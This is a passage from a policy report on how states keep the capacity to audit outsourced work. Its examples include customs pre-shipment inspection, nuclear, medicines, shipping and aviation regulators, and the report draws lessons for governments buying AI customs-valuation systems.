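### Who controlled the tools and who could see their errors

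| Tool | Who controlled it | Who could see it fail | Whether gains lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cards, Andhra Pradesh | Banks and their contractors, under state contracts | Recipients, who knew what they had been paid | Still present about two years after rollout began |
| Tablets, Ghana | Individual collectors | Collectors, who could see whether they had found the house | Measured for six weeks |
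| Audit formula, Senegal | The tax administration, whose inspectors did the audits | Inspectors, and researchers who compared the two halves | No gain |
| AI Consult, Kenya | Penda's managers and quality team | The quality team and outside physicians, but often not patients | Measured for 11 weeks |
| Attendance records, Rajasthan | A non-governmental organisation, with exemptions left to the health administration | Anyone who found the health post empty | Gone after 18 months |
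| Assignment of inspectors, Madagascar | Customs, then a third party | Researchers with the assignment records | Insiders found a new method |

Outside control helped in Andhra Pradesh, where the banks earned a 2 per cent commission on payments through the new system and so had a reason to make it work. It was not enough in Rajasthan or Madagascar, where an outsider ran the tool but insiders still controlled part of the process around it. An AI valuation system in customs would have the same weakness. An officer could defeat the AI by reclassifying a shipment of pumps as spare parts, however accurate it was in tests. An audit therefore has to cover the officials who enter the data and approve exceptions, as well as the model.

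The people a tool affects are sometimes the best placed to check it. A worker in Andhra Pradesh knew whether she had been paid, and her fingerprint reader printed a receipt. Patients in Nairobi were much less able to check their treatment. Of those whose clinician had given them inappropriate medicines, 7.9 per cent sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 per cent of other patients. The first group may have been less likely to do so because they had got the medicines they wanted. Patients' complaints, like importers', are therefore a poor guide to a tool's errors.

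Short trials can make a tool look better than it is. The Rajasthan trial would have looked like a success if it had ended after six weeks. The Indian payment trial is more reassuring, since villages with the new system had used it for more than 14 months on average by the time of the survey, and the researchers saw no sign that the effects were changing. Longer-term evidence may come from Ghana. IGC's *Building tax capacity at scale* describes a plan to offer a domestically developed tax system to 64 local governments in random order and measure its effects on the state more broadly.

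### What the trials left unmeasured

Researchers in these trials mostly measured service outcomes, such as wages received, taxes collected and treatment errors, rather than whether the agency could still audit or replace the tool.

Testing whether staff have learned skills that would outlast a tool could cost little. AI Consult already ran silently for some clinicians, who did not see its alerts, so Penda could switch a random half of its experienced users to silent mode for a month. If the share of their first alerts that were red stayed at 35 per cent, they would have learned something that lasts without the tool. In Madina, the municipality could take the tablets away from half of the collectors for the next campaign. To test auditing, researchers could plant known mistakes in a tool's output, in cases where no one would come to harm, and count how many the staff caught. Agencies may not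 welcome a test that could embarrass them, and a company that pays for a trial has little reason to suggest one.

Of these cases, Andhra Pradesh's change of banks came closest to a test of replacement. But it happened before the lottery, and the state chose those eight districts because their banks had failed, so there is no comparison group. The state also replaced one set of contractors with another, which is easier than taking work back after the agency's own staff have gone.

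## What happened when states contracted out inspection and engineering

It is hard for a state to take work back when the people who used to do it have left, and harder when its staff never did it. Dozens of customs services have faced this problem after hiring foreign companies, from 1985 onward, to value imports, the job an AI valuation system would do now. Some of these contracts ran for ten years or more before they ended, so they are the closest long-run comparison for a state that buys AI before training its own valuers.

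### Why governments hired foreign inspectors

Import duties supplied an average of 23 per cent of central government revenue in developing countries in 1990 (Yang 2008, *Integrity for Hire*). Importers understated prices to pay less duty, and some customs officers accepted bribes to allow it. Even honest officers had trouble finding out what goods cost in the country that made them. Many customs services used lists of minimum prices but could not keep them up to date (Mikuriya 2009, *The evolution of customs valuation in the developing world*).

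Pre-shipment inspection offered a way round both problems, because the inspectors worked abroad for a company with a reputation to protect. The Swiss company SGS ran the first programme, for Indonesia, in 1985. By the end of 2000, 50 countries had tried one, and a handful of European companies did nearly all the work. The IMF and the World Bank often recommended these programmes while they were urging governments to contract out public services.

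An importer of 2,000 pumps would tell the company's local office about the order. The company's agent in the exporting country would inspect the pumps at the factory or port and send the importing government a report on their quantity, tariff category and value. Customs officers still collected the duty when the container arrived. The company typically charged about 1 per cent of the goods' value, with a minimum of around $250. For the underpriced pumps in the earlier customs example, the report would cost $700, and the government could use it to recover the missing $3,000 in duty.

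The reports could also expose dishonest officers, because a supervisor could compare the duty each report implied with the duty officers had collected. But this worked only if someone made the comparison and wanted to act on it.

### Effects on revenue and fraud

Yang compared import duties before and after 19 countries started inspection programmes, using 85 other developing countries to help control for general trends. Duties rose by 15 to 30 per cent in the first five years. Revenue from other taxes barely changed, so economic growth or generally better government probably don't explain the rise. He also found an increase when he compared only years in which a country had the same national leader, finance minister and head of customs.

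The inspection programmes seem to have raised more in duties than they cost. On Yang's lowest estimate, a country with $100 million of imports and $15.25 million of duties would collect about $2.3 million more a year. Inspecting 90 per cent of the imports would cost $0.9 million, so each dollar of fees would bring in roughly $2.50.

Some doubt remains because governments chose when to start inspection. Countries that adopted it were especially likely to do so in the year after a new finance minister took office, and a new minister may have cleaned up customs in other ways too. Looking only at periods of stable leadership helps, but Yang acknowledges that ministers who raise revenue may also keep their jobs longer.

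Yang also looked for signs of fraud in trade statistics. If other countries report sending $100 million of goods to a country that records only $80 million arriving, importers have probably understated the value of some goods. For the nine countries with suitable data, the share of reported exports that the importing country recorded rose by about 7 per cent in the first five years of inspection, but he found no such improvement after that. Duties stayed high in later years, but he is less sure that inspection was the cause.

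Some importers avoided inspection. Between 1989 and 1992 the Philippines inspected less than half of its imports, and importers moved goods into categories that the inspectors did not check. The government extended inspection to nearly all imports in March 1992. Mikuriya reports that smuggling then increased.

Fraud can worsen in some countries even when the average across countries improves. Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga (2006), in *Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption*, use a model to show that inspection could either raise or lower fraud, because it changes the incentives of importers and of the officers who collude with them. In their data, under-invoicing fell in the Philippines but rose in Argentina and Indonesia. These results can be consistent with Yang's, which are averages across countries. Total duties can also rise while under-invoicing gets worse, if imports grow.

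Differences in governments' ability to use the reports may explain part of the difference. *Committing to civil service reform* concludes that inspection works best where customs already performs fairly well, because it makes evaders cheaper to catch. Where inspection is the only reform, it is more likely to burden the budget. Yet Yang found that poorer countries with more corrupt bureaucracies were the most likely to adopt it. These governments were often the least able to use inspection, and the same could easily happen with AI.

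The details of a contract can undermine inspection, as they did in Bangladesh. The country's first programme, in 1993, let importers decide whether to use an inspector and which company to hire. The companies competed for customers by certifying low prices, and the government in effect abandoned the programme in 1997. When it tried again in 2000, it made inspection compulsory and gave each company its own region. Mikuriya found that Bangladesh had still not audited the companies' performance, although it had told the IMF for three years that it was ready to.

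### Whether customs services learned to value goods

Yang's estimate is too imprecise to settle whether years of inspectors' reports taught officers what goods were worth. If officers had learned this, the extra revenue should have lasted after the inspectors left. Six of his 19 countries ended their programmes by 2000, and his best estimate is that their duties afterwards were only about 1 per cent higher than if they had never had a programme. That suggests the gain disappeared, but the data are consistent with anything from a quarter lower to nearly 40 per cent higher. Most of the six had stopped only one to three years before his data end, and one of them, Indonesia, ended its programme just before the Asian financial crisis.

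Mikuriya's evidence is more detailed but less systematic. He studied the Philippines, Kenya, Bangladesh and Togo through documents and interviews, and found little sign that companies passed on their skills to the customs services. They had good reason not to, since a customs service that could value its own imports would stop paying them. Mikuriya headed the World Customs Organization, which represents customs services, so he may have been inclined to take their side, but his account of the companies' incentives does not depend on his being impartial.

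In the Philippines, customs had little part in negotiating the contract with SGS, the inspection company. It relied on SGS's price database instead of building its own, and had difficulty getting the database transferred when the contract ended in 2000. The training and study tours in the contract were of limited value. Officers apparently learned most from arguing over importers' appeals against SGS's valuations. Importers lodged about 160 appeals a week, and a joint committee of customs and SGS staff had to settle them, so officers saw how SGS reached its prices.

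Kenya did better. It outsourced customs inspection from 1994 to 2005 under four contracts, most of them short, and its revenue authority helped negotiate them. The authority could ask for more at each renewal. Its officers came to work in the company's local office, took over part of the job there, and eventually obtained the valuation database. The authority also paid its staff well and could dismiss corrupt ones. But it did not modernise its computers or start auditing importers after their goods had cleared customs until 2005, the year the last contract ended.

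In both countries, reform sped up after the inspectors left. Mikuriya concludes that relying on the companies delayed reform, but governments may instead have ended the contracts when they were ready to reform. He also had no comparison with customs services that never hired inspectors, some of which probably did not learn to value goods either. In Togo, political instability and a lack of foreign assistance would have held customs back anyway.

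Ending inspection seems to have cost less than governments feared. A study of the Philippines found no loss of revenue when the country changed its valuation rules and dropped the inspectors in the same year. Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia also reported no loss after they stopped. Their officers may have been more capable than anyone had assumed, or inspection may have become less useful. In Kenya, the gap between importers' invoices and inspectors' prices gradually narrowed as traders adjusted to the inspectors' values. Elsewhere, traders learned which prices would pass and declared the lowest of them. Importers would presumably probe an AI system in the same way, but much faster.

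Some evidence suggests that customs officers learn from routine work. *ICTD Working Paper 62*, from a research centre on tax in developing countries, reports less customs fraud in products that a country imports more often, and attributes this to officers applying what they learned from similar declarations. Errors in trade statistics also tend to even out for goods that arrive in large volumes, which could explain part of the pattern. If officers do learn this way, a customs service that contracts out routine inspections loses some of the practice that keeps it competent.

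### Why trade rules now restrict inspection

Inspection became less useful for valuation around 2000, when most developing countries had to apply a World Trade Organization agreement that bases duty on the price the importer paid. Inspectors could no longer set the value, only supply a reason to question it. Between 2001 and 2008 the number of governments with traditional inspection contracts fell from 41 to 14. The companies moved into services at the port of arrival, and another 17 customs authorities bought these or a more selective form of inspection. Under a seven-year contract of this kind that Togo signed in 2006, the company's employees operated the container scanners. The company also continued to check documents outside the country, so customs officers had little more opportunity to learn valuation than before.

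*Measure 10.5* of the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, forbids members to require pre-shipment inspection for tariff classification or customs valuation, and encourages them not to add new requirements of other kinds. The rule was written to reduce costs rather than to help customs services learn. The International Trade Centre's *Technical note on the WTO Trade Facilitation Agreement* explains that compulsory inspection can be an unnecessary and expensive barrier to trade.

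Negotiators argued about whether states could manage without pre-shipment inspection. In the WTO's *Proposals on Pre-Shipment Inspections* (2006), the European Communities and Taiwan accepted that ending inspection could require a functioning customs service, and suggested transition periods. Their draft text, *Pre-Shipment Inspections* (2006), would have ended all compulsory inspection, including for purposes other than valuation. Angola objected in a 2007 WTO paper, also called *Pre-Shipment Inspections*, that it was unwise to make states give up inspection before they had shown they could do the work themselves. It added that more than half of the programmes running in 1995 had since ended voluntarily. Angola also said that its own customs service was already capable and had exempted most goods from inspection.

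The International Trade Centre expects countries to need one year on average to comply. It says staff need training in new ways to manage valuation, and that audits after clearance can correct mistakes made at the border. One year is enough to repeal a law, but eleven years passed between Kenya's first customs contract and its last.

Some countries still use preshipment inspection. Cambodia and Pakistan described their systems to WTO members in April 2026, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Customs Valuation Committee Discusses Preshipment Inspection Issues*. At the committee's June meeting, Indonesia complained for the second time about Mexico's use of estimated prices at customs. Mexico replied that it uses the estimates to crack down on evasion, not to set the value of goods. A country that used AI to estimate prices would probably need to give the same answer, and would then need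 officers who could investigate the price the importer really paid.

### When donors hire the officials

Aid can also weaken an agency by taking its staff. Donors often run projects through a *project implementation unit*, an office beside or outside the ministry with its own managers and pay scales. The project gets done, but the unit bypasses ordinary civil servants and often recruits the best of them.

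*Donor Fragmentation and Bureaucratic Quality in Aid Recipients* (Stephen Knack and Aminur Rahman, 2007) models how donors weaken ministries by hiring away their officials. A donor gains when it hires a capable official for its own project, but the damage to the ministry falls on every project in the country. A donor that pays for most of those projects bears most of the damage, so it has more reason to hold back than one of many small donors, which has little. The paper also compares aid-receiving countries from 1982 to 2001 and finds that the quality of the bureaucracy tended to decline where aid was split among more donors.

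Knack and Rahman did not observe the hiring, and they measured quality with an outside rating. Donors might also crowd into countries whose governments are already in trouble. But the mechanism is plausible, and the World Bank had a similar problem in the Philippines. Its *Customs Modernization Handbook* acknowledges that planners of a project to computerise tax and customs underestimated the risk of losing qualified staff, because they expected large training programmes to reduce it. Low civil service pay contributed to the problem, and training alone would have made people more attractive to other employers.

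A donor-funded AI pilot could do similar damage with far fewer hires. A customs service may have only two people who understand both valuation and data, and the pilot needs both of them. If they move to the project office or the supplier, the service will have no one left to audit the AI, even before the trial ends.

### Engineering in richer states

Rich countries have contracted out engineering for long enough to show what happens to agencies that once had the skill. *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (2023), by Zachary Liscow, Will Nober and Cailin Slattery, surveyed US state highway officials and road builders and compared their answers with what states paid for road projects. Roads tended to cost more where state transport departments had fewer employees per resident, where respondents reported high consultant costs, and where fewer companies bid.

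Staffing may affect costs because a department with too few engineers may issue vague plans, and a contractor who expects trouble will bid higher or charge for changes later. But the comparison covers only 50 states, which differ in many other ways. For example, a state with expensive or complicated roads may hire more consultants because the work is difficult.

When Britain privatised its railway in the mid-1990s, a new company called Railtrack took over the track but hired contractors to maintain it. Much of the old state railway's engineering knowledge went to those contractors or left the industry. On 17 October 2000 a rail shattered under an express train near Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. Cracks had been growing in the rail, and Railtrack and its contractor had known for months that it needed replacing.

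By the time of the accident, Railtrack was no longer an informed customer. It did not know how many other rails were in the same condition, so it imposed more than a thousand emergency speed limits, which disrupted train services for months. Railtrack went into administration a year after the accident. In 2003 its successor, Network Rail, decided to take track maintenance back from the contractors, and thousands of their workers transferred to Network Rail.

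One accident can't show that contracting out made the railway more dangerous. Fatal train accidents in Britain kept getting rarer after privatisation, and engineers elsewhere also understood this kind of cracking poorly. There is much stronger evidence that Railtrack lost knowledge of its own assets than that privatisation made trains less safe.

### Whether consultants hollow out government

Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that governments learn by doing, so an agency that keeps hiring consultants gradually loses the ability to do the work and then the ability to judge it, which makes it need consultants again. The consultants have little reason to teach their client, and may also be advising companies with an interest in the result. This is much the same as Cohen and Levinthal's argument about lockout, except that here a supplier profits from the client's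 lost ability.

Selection could explain this pattern, because weak agencies outsource more and may have lacked expertise before the consultants arrived. Pre-shipment inspection is a clear example, since poorer and more corrupt countries were more likely to buy it. Caps on staff numbers or pay can produce the same pattern by driving engineers out and leaving consultants as the only way to get the work done. In that case, banning consultants would leave the agency with neither engineers nor consultants.

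Railtrack is less open to this objection. The government broke up the railway because it favoured private ownership and competition, not because the state railway lacked engineers. Their knowledge was scattered afterwards, which fits Mazzucato and Collington's account of lost skills, but the customs services in Bangladesh and Togo had mostly never acquired the skills. For those two countries, the evidence supports at most the claim that contracts gave governments a reason to put off reform. Kenya's experience suggests that a determined customer can limit the damage, but Kenya was also reforming its revenue authority, so it is hard to say how much the contracts contributed.

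*The Big Con* relies mainly on case histories, which can show how outsourcing might erode an agency's expertise but not how common this is. A convincing test would need agencies that had to outsource for reasons unrelated to their competence, such as a hiring freeze imposed on some offices by lottery or an arbitrary rule. Researchers would then measure what the staff could still do ten years later.

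### Where AI differs from a contractor

The clearest difference between inspection companies and AI is the cost of one more case. An inspection company charged at least about $250 per report, which is partly why governments exempted small shipments. The exemptions gave importers a loophole but left officers some goods to value themselves. Once an AI system is running, valuing another shipment costs almost nothing, so there is no financial reason to leave any to staff. In the example of three inspectorates, the share of cases that went to the AI determined whether a state kept enough people to audit it.

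High fees also gave governments a reason to end the contracts. Worldwide, inspection companies earned about $500 million a year in the 1990s. Customs officers told Mikuriya that the fees came to several times their own service's budget, and critics of the Philippine contract said it was poor value. A cheap AI system will attract less of that scrutiny. But a customs service could also afford to run a rival's system on the same shipments as a second opinion, whereas sending two inspectors to every factory would have been absurd.

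AI systems also change more often than contracted inspectors. Kenya could review its inspectors each time a contract expired, and an agent was unlikely to value a pump very differently from one month to the next. An AI supplier can replace the model overnight. If an officer takes 30 weeks to check an audit sample by hand, the system may have changed by the time she finishes. The contract should therefore require the supplier to announce changes and keep old versions available for comparison.

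The last difference matters most for a state that wants to take the work back. Network Rail could hire the people who had been maintaining the track. Kenyan officers could learn beside the inspectors, and Philippine officers could at least argue with theirs. When an AI system does the work, the state has no such people to hire, learn from or argue with. The supplier's engineers know the software but may never have priced a pump.

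If the contract allows it, however, a government can keep a working copy of the system after the supplier leaves, which it could never have done with an inspection company. The copy would keep containers moving. But prices change, and the copy would go out of date, as the old lists of minimum prices did, unless somebody in the service could tell which of its estimates had become wrong.

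## Regulators that oversee technology their country does not make

Bangladesh hired foreign companies to value its imports and went for years without auditing them. Other states have employed people specifically to judge technology that nobody in the country makes, such as reactors, medicines, ships and aircraft. Their record is the strongest evidence that people can learn to check a technology without producing it. But these overseers had help that a customs service buying AI would not have.

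### The nuclear regulator of the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates had never run a nuclear power station when it created a nuclear regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR), by law in September 2009. Three months later the state-owned Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation chose a consortium led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation to build four reactors at Barakah, in Abu Dhabi. FANR licensed construction of the first two in 2012 and allowed the operator to load fuel into the first in February 2020. Its staff therefore had more than ten years to learn before they had to oversee a working reactor.

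The UAE's Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) began by hiring people who already knew the job. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards, reviewed FANR in December 2011. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011) records that FANR had 128 staff. Emiratis made up 53 per cent of them and mostly held entry-level jobs, while the senior staff came largely from countries with established nuclear regulators. Outside consultants did half the work of reviewing the application to build the first two reactors, about 18 person-years.

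The foreign experts also had to train Emiratis. Each young Emirati engineer had a mentor and a work plan, and 166 students were being educated at home or abroad in return for five years' work in the nuclear sector. The IAEA team praised the arrangement that let graduates choose between FANR and ENEC on comparable terms. Without comparable terms, the company could have hired away the regulator's best recruits, much as donors hire away civil servants.

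Emiratis gradually took over more of the jobs at FANR, the UAE's nuclear regulator. By 2016 it had 202 staff, 125 of them Emirati, according to an article by Corrina Thomson, although foreigners still held 63 of the 146 jobs in the operations division. Gulf News' *76% of UAE's nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis* reports the share after all four reactors had opened. These figures do not show how many Emiratis hold the hardest technical jobs. FANR's then director general, Christer Viktorsson, told Khaleej Times that the authority had to train experts itself because "we can't easily hire them from outside". Its inspectors take a 25-week course on the Barakah plant.

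### Using the Korean regulator's work

Korea's regulator had already approved two similar reactors at Shin Kori, so FANR relied mainly on the Korean review for about 60 per cent of the sections in the safety report. FANR took responsibility for the result in those sections and did its own review of the rest.

A section had to pass five tests before FANR would rely on the Korean review:

- The applicant's documents gave FANR enough information to judge the other four points.
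- Korea's requirements were consistent with FANR's own.
- The Korean reviewers had clearly explained the technical basis of their assessment.
- No design change since the Korean reactors had a significant effect on safety.
- No change in how the plant would operate had a significant effect on safety either.

FANR itself reviewed anything specific to the Emirates, including sandstorms, earthquakes, the temperature of the cooling water and the grid's different frequency. It received the full Korean safety evaluations and could ask the Korean reviewers why they had accepted a particular section. FANR would have learned from a certificate alone that Korea was satisfied, but not whether the reasons applied in Abu Dhabi.

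Relying on Korea had risks. The IAEA team saw a case in which the Korean regulator appeared to be working for ENEC, the company FANR was supposed to regulate, and warned about conflicts of interest. Korea also discovered in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had faked quality certificates for parts in its own reactors. FANR needed its own inspectors to check for counterfeit and fraudulent parts, which it did both at Barakah and at suppliers' sites. By 2016 it had found no such parts, Thomson reports.

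### What an informed customer does

The nuclear industry calls an informed customer an "intelligent customer". The idea matters to regulators because none employs every specialist it needs. Under IAEA guidance, a regulator may hire consultants, but its own staff should be able to supervise them and judge their work independently.

FANR's senior staff assessed the consultants' work, and FANR wrote the final safety evaluations. Consultants had to disclose conflicts of interest, and a chief scientist was responsible for resolving disagreements among experts. Reviewers discussed technical problems with the Korean builder in workshops, but they could close an issue only through a formal written request and answer. The resulting record of why FANR had accepted each point would help its staff after the consultants left.

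The IAEA team thought FANR could act as an intelligent customer and that its even split of work between staff and consultants was well balanced. The team was less positive about inspections, because FANR had no explicit procedure for supervising and evaluating the consultants who accompanied its inspectors.

A customs service could apply the same idea to an audit of its AI system. If a consultancy priced the 400 sample shipments, officers could price a random 40 of them again without seeing the consultancy's figures. That would take one officer three weeks instead of 30. A sample of 40 is too small to distinguish a 5 per cent error rate from a 10 per cent one, but it would expose a consultancy that was guessing. Pricing the shipments again would also give the officers some practice.

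### How far the Emirati example goes

International reviews of FANR have mostly been favourable. A follow-up mission in 2015 found significant progress on the 2011 recommendations, according to Thomson. In May 2026 a drone strike near the plant started a generator fire and cut outside power to one reactor. An IAEA team later visited and praised FANR's oversight and technical competence, but recommended stronger emergency arrangements and better coordination between safety and security, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says Barakah drone-strike response was effective* (2026).

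These reviews are evidence of competence, but the government invites them and knows when they are coming. Two of the 13 reviewers in 2011 came from the Korean and American regulators, both of which had cooperation agreements with FANR. The team still called the high proportion of foreign staff a vulnerability and worried that FANR might depend too much on a few individuals. FANR was strongest where the government had concentrated its money and attention, and the team found weaker oversight of hospitals and companies that used radioactive materials. Some of them had no radiation protection programme, and FANR had not yet inspected every facility where patients receive radiation.

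The team also asked what would happen if the government badly wanted the electricity but FANR was not ready in time, or was not convinced that the plant was safe. ENEC had planned to start commercial operation in May 2017, but the first reactor did not begin until April 2021. FANR spent almost five years on the application for an operating licence. It reviewed 14,000 pages, carried out more than 185 inspections and asked for about 2,000 more pieces of information, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*. The delay had several causes, including the time the plant's operators needed to prepare, so it shows that the government could tolerate a long wait but does not prove that FANR resisted pressure.

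The Emirates were rich, so they are a poor stand-in for a low-capacity state. The Korean reactor contract was worth about $20 billion. FANR, the nuclear regulator, had around 240 staff in 2018. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $48 million a year, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of the contract. The valuation system in the earlier customs example costs $10 million a year, so a regulator of that size would cost almost five times as much as the AI it oversaw. Customs needs far fewer overseers than a nuclear plant, but a small service still has to pay for a minimum number of experts, however cheap its AI is.

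Bangladesh will be a more relevant test. Its first reactor, which Russia supplied, achieved a sustained nuclear reaction in October 2026, and FANR has advised the country on import and export controls. Nobody yet knows how well its regulator will oversee a working plant.

### Medicines and reliance on other regulators

Many poorer countries regulate medicines that they import. The World Health Organization (WHO) grades their regulators from level 1 to level 4. GMP Publishing's *WHO* describes level 3 as a stable, well-functioning and integrated system, and level 4 as an advanced one committed to continual improvement. In WHO's African region, regulators in seven of the 47 countries (15 per cent) had reached level 3 by 2025, up from two in 2018, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025). WHO officials have usually estimated that about three in ten countries worldwide have adequate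 regulators.

Regulators in the other countries can use a foreign regulator's assessment in making their own decisions, a practice called regulatory reliance. Suppose a European regulator has approved a malaria medicine, and the company wants to sell it in a country whose regulator employs six pharmacists. The company applies to the national regulator and supplies the European assessment. The pharmacists first check that the medicine has the same ingredients, strength and factory as the one approved in Europe, because a company could sell a different version abroad. They then consider what the European reviewers had no reason to study, such as whether the tablets survive two years in a hot, humid warehouse. They can approve or refuse the medicine, and if they approve it, they later test samples from pharmacies and collect reports of side effects.

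The pharmacists can do this without repeating the clinical trials, but they need to know whose assessments to trust. WHO publishes a list for this purpose, and a regulator must reach level 3 to join it, according to Devex. By August 2025 the list covered 39 agencies, according to PAHO (2025), WHO's regional office for the Americas. In July 2026 WHO published an interim list of 12 medical device regulators whose reviews others can draw on, according to *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* (Eglovitch, 2026). According to the interim list's introduction, the final decision rests with whoever uses the list.

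Relying on foreign assessments helps most with approval, which weak regulators already manage best. Up to 46 of the 47 African countries can assess the quality of medicines for approval, but only 25 regularly check all medical products on the market. A foreign assessment does not help a regulator detect fakes that arrive later. Legal powers can also quickly get ahead of practice. In the same regional figures, the share of countries with an authority mandated to regulate medical devices rose from 51 per cent in 2021 to 85 per cent in 2025.

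African governments are also pooling their experts in the African Medicines Agency, which became operational in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2025, six years after its founding treaty of 2019. Adepoju's *Africa’s New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel* (2026) describes the mix of national regulators and regional schemes that the agency inherited. Only 31 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the treaty by 2026, according to Health Policy Watch's *Call for 24 Countries to Ratify African Medicines Agency Treaty ‘Without Delay’*. The agency still depends on outside help. The European Commission granted €10 million towards setting it up, and the European Union's medicines regulator has extended its cooperation until January 2029 (EMA, *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*). A similar agency for AI might suit small states, but it would probably arrive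 years after they had bought the systems.

### Ships and the inspectors their owners pay

A ship must follow the safety rules enforced by its *flag state*, the country where its owner registers it. Most flag states delegate technical surveys to *classification societies*, private organisations that employ marine engineers and certify ships. The shipowner usually chooses and pays the society, much as importers chose their own inspectors in Bangladesh's first customs programme.

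Port inspections provide a check on this arrangement. Under an agreement known as the Paris MoU, maritime authorities from Europe and Canada inspect foreign ships that enter their ports, and can detain a ship until its owner fixes serious defects. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives each flag's total inspections and detentions over three years.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Share detained | List |
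|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Togo | 213 | 28 | 13.1% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The Marshall Islands and Liberia have no significant shipbuilding industry, and they delegate more than most flag states, even having private companies based in the United States run their ship registries. Yet their ships do far better in port inspections than those of Togo or Cameroon. Oversight can therefore be good or very poor when a state delegates it.

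Incentives probably explain much of the difference. Owners of modern ships want a flag that ports trust, because ports inspect ships with a low risk rating less often. Ships can get that rating only if their flag is on the white list and has shown that it has been audited by the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. A registry that earns its fees from modern fleets has a reason to reject bad ships, while one that attracts owners turned away by other flags has a reason to overlook problems. The figures partly reflect the age and type of ship each flag attracts, but deciding which ships to accept is part of a flag state's job.

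Tanzania is on the black list, yet its medicines regulator was the first in Africa to reach WHO's level 3, in 2018.

The lists also deal sensibly with small numbers. Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) sets an acceptable detention rate of 7 per cent. A flag goes on the black list when its detentions exceed

N × 0.07 + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

where N is the number of inspections. For Cameroon's 138 inspections the limit was 15 detentions, and it had 44. India had only one detention in 45 inspections but is on the grey list, because even a flag with a true rate of 7 per cent would have one or none in 45 about one time in six. A customs service could use the same formula to decide whether an AI supplier had broken a limit on errors or had simply been unlucky in a small audit.

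The port inspectors can also trace failures to the classification societies. In 2018 they held societies responsible for 97 of 566 detentions (17 per cent), according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*. In 2025 the Paris MoU saw a measurable decline in the quality of some societies, although only three were in the low category and none in the lowest. The inspectors can do little about ships that pass along the coast without calling at a port. These ships are a growing problem, and some have false flags and fraudulent certificates.

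### Aviation audits and the Boeing 737 MAX

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well states oversee aviation, whether or not they make aircraft. The law firm Deneys explains that a state's score is the percentage of applicable questions, across eight areas such as airworthiness and pilot licensing, on which an auditor finds it satisfactory. The average for 2022 to 2024 was about 68 per cent. States scored lowest, at 57 per cent, on resolving safety problems they had found. They scored 63 per cent on both continuing surveillance and qualified technical staff. As with medicines, states find it easier to adopt rules and issue approvals than to keep checking.

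Nigeria's score rose quickly, from 70 per cent in 2023 to 91 per cent in April 2026, subject to further validation, according to Oriental News. Nigerian officials credit an analysis of root causes and a plan to correct them. Some of the gain may reflect better paperwork, since a state that knows the questions can prepare for them, but the audit still shows the state which parts of its oversight are missing.

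ICAO's audits cannot protect a state from a mistake by the country that designed the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), one of the most experienced aviation regulators in the world, lets employees of aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees at Boeing. During the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing extended its flight-control software so that it could move part of the tail about four times as far as the original safety assessment had assumed. The software relied on a single sensor, and the FAA did not fully understand the change when it certified the aircraft in 2017.

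Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, after faulty sensor readings triggered their flight-control software. The crashes killed 346 people. Congressional investigators blamed Boeing for withholding information and the FAA for weak oversight of the work it had delegated to the company. The FAA had plenty of engineers, but knowledge of the software was scattered among people who did not see the whole system. A small customs service could have the same problem if its data scientist knows that the supplier has changed the model but its valuers do not.

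Indonesia and Ethiopia, like other countries, had relied on the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, Ethiopia, China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European Union followed a day later, and the United States waited until 13 March. Grounding an aircraft takes authority but not much engineering knowledge, so a weak regulator can do it if airlines have other aircraft to fly. Deciding whether it is safe to fly again takes more of that knowledge. The European regulator carried out its own test flights and cleared the 737 MAX in January 2021, two months after the American regulator, the FAA. It had the engineers to make its own judgement when the FAA's was in doubt, whereas a regulator without engineers would have had to choose whom to believe.

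### What a customs service buying AI would lack

FANR's five tests can help judge whether a customs service could rely on somebody else's assessment of its valuation system. A good contract could secure the documents. But no foreign regulator has a recognised process for approving customs valuation systems, so the service has no assessment to compare with its own requirements and no reviewer to question. FANR could also use the reactors at Shin Kori as a fixed point of comparison, whereas an AI supplier can replace its model between one shipment and the next. Conditions of use differ too, because the goods, the importers and their methods of evasion vary from port to port.

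AI that reads medical images comes closer to passing. Regulators in rich countries already approve such products as medical devices, and other regulators can use WHO's new list to see whose reviews they can rely on. A health ministry could reasonably rely on a foreign review of the software's design and testing. It would still have to check whether the product works on its own patients and X-ray machines, just as FANR reviewed the risk from sandstorms itself, and check again after each update. Only about half of African countries regularly do such continued checks on medical products in general.

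The older industries also have international standards. An inspector in Halifax and one in Rotterdam can detain the same ship for the same defect because their governments have signed the same conventions. Governments have agreed on principles for AI, and standards bodies have published rules for how organisations should manage it, but none of these sets the share of undervalued shipments that a customs service's system may miss. Each customs service has to set its own limit and defend it against the supplier.

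FANR also issued separate licences for site selection, site preparation, construction and operation, so it could have refused before the government had spent most of the money. A customs service could copy this by requiring a new approval before a system moves from a trial to one port, and from one port to the whole country. At each stage it would need enough valuers to clear containers without the AI, because otherwise it could not refuse the system.

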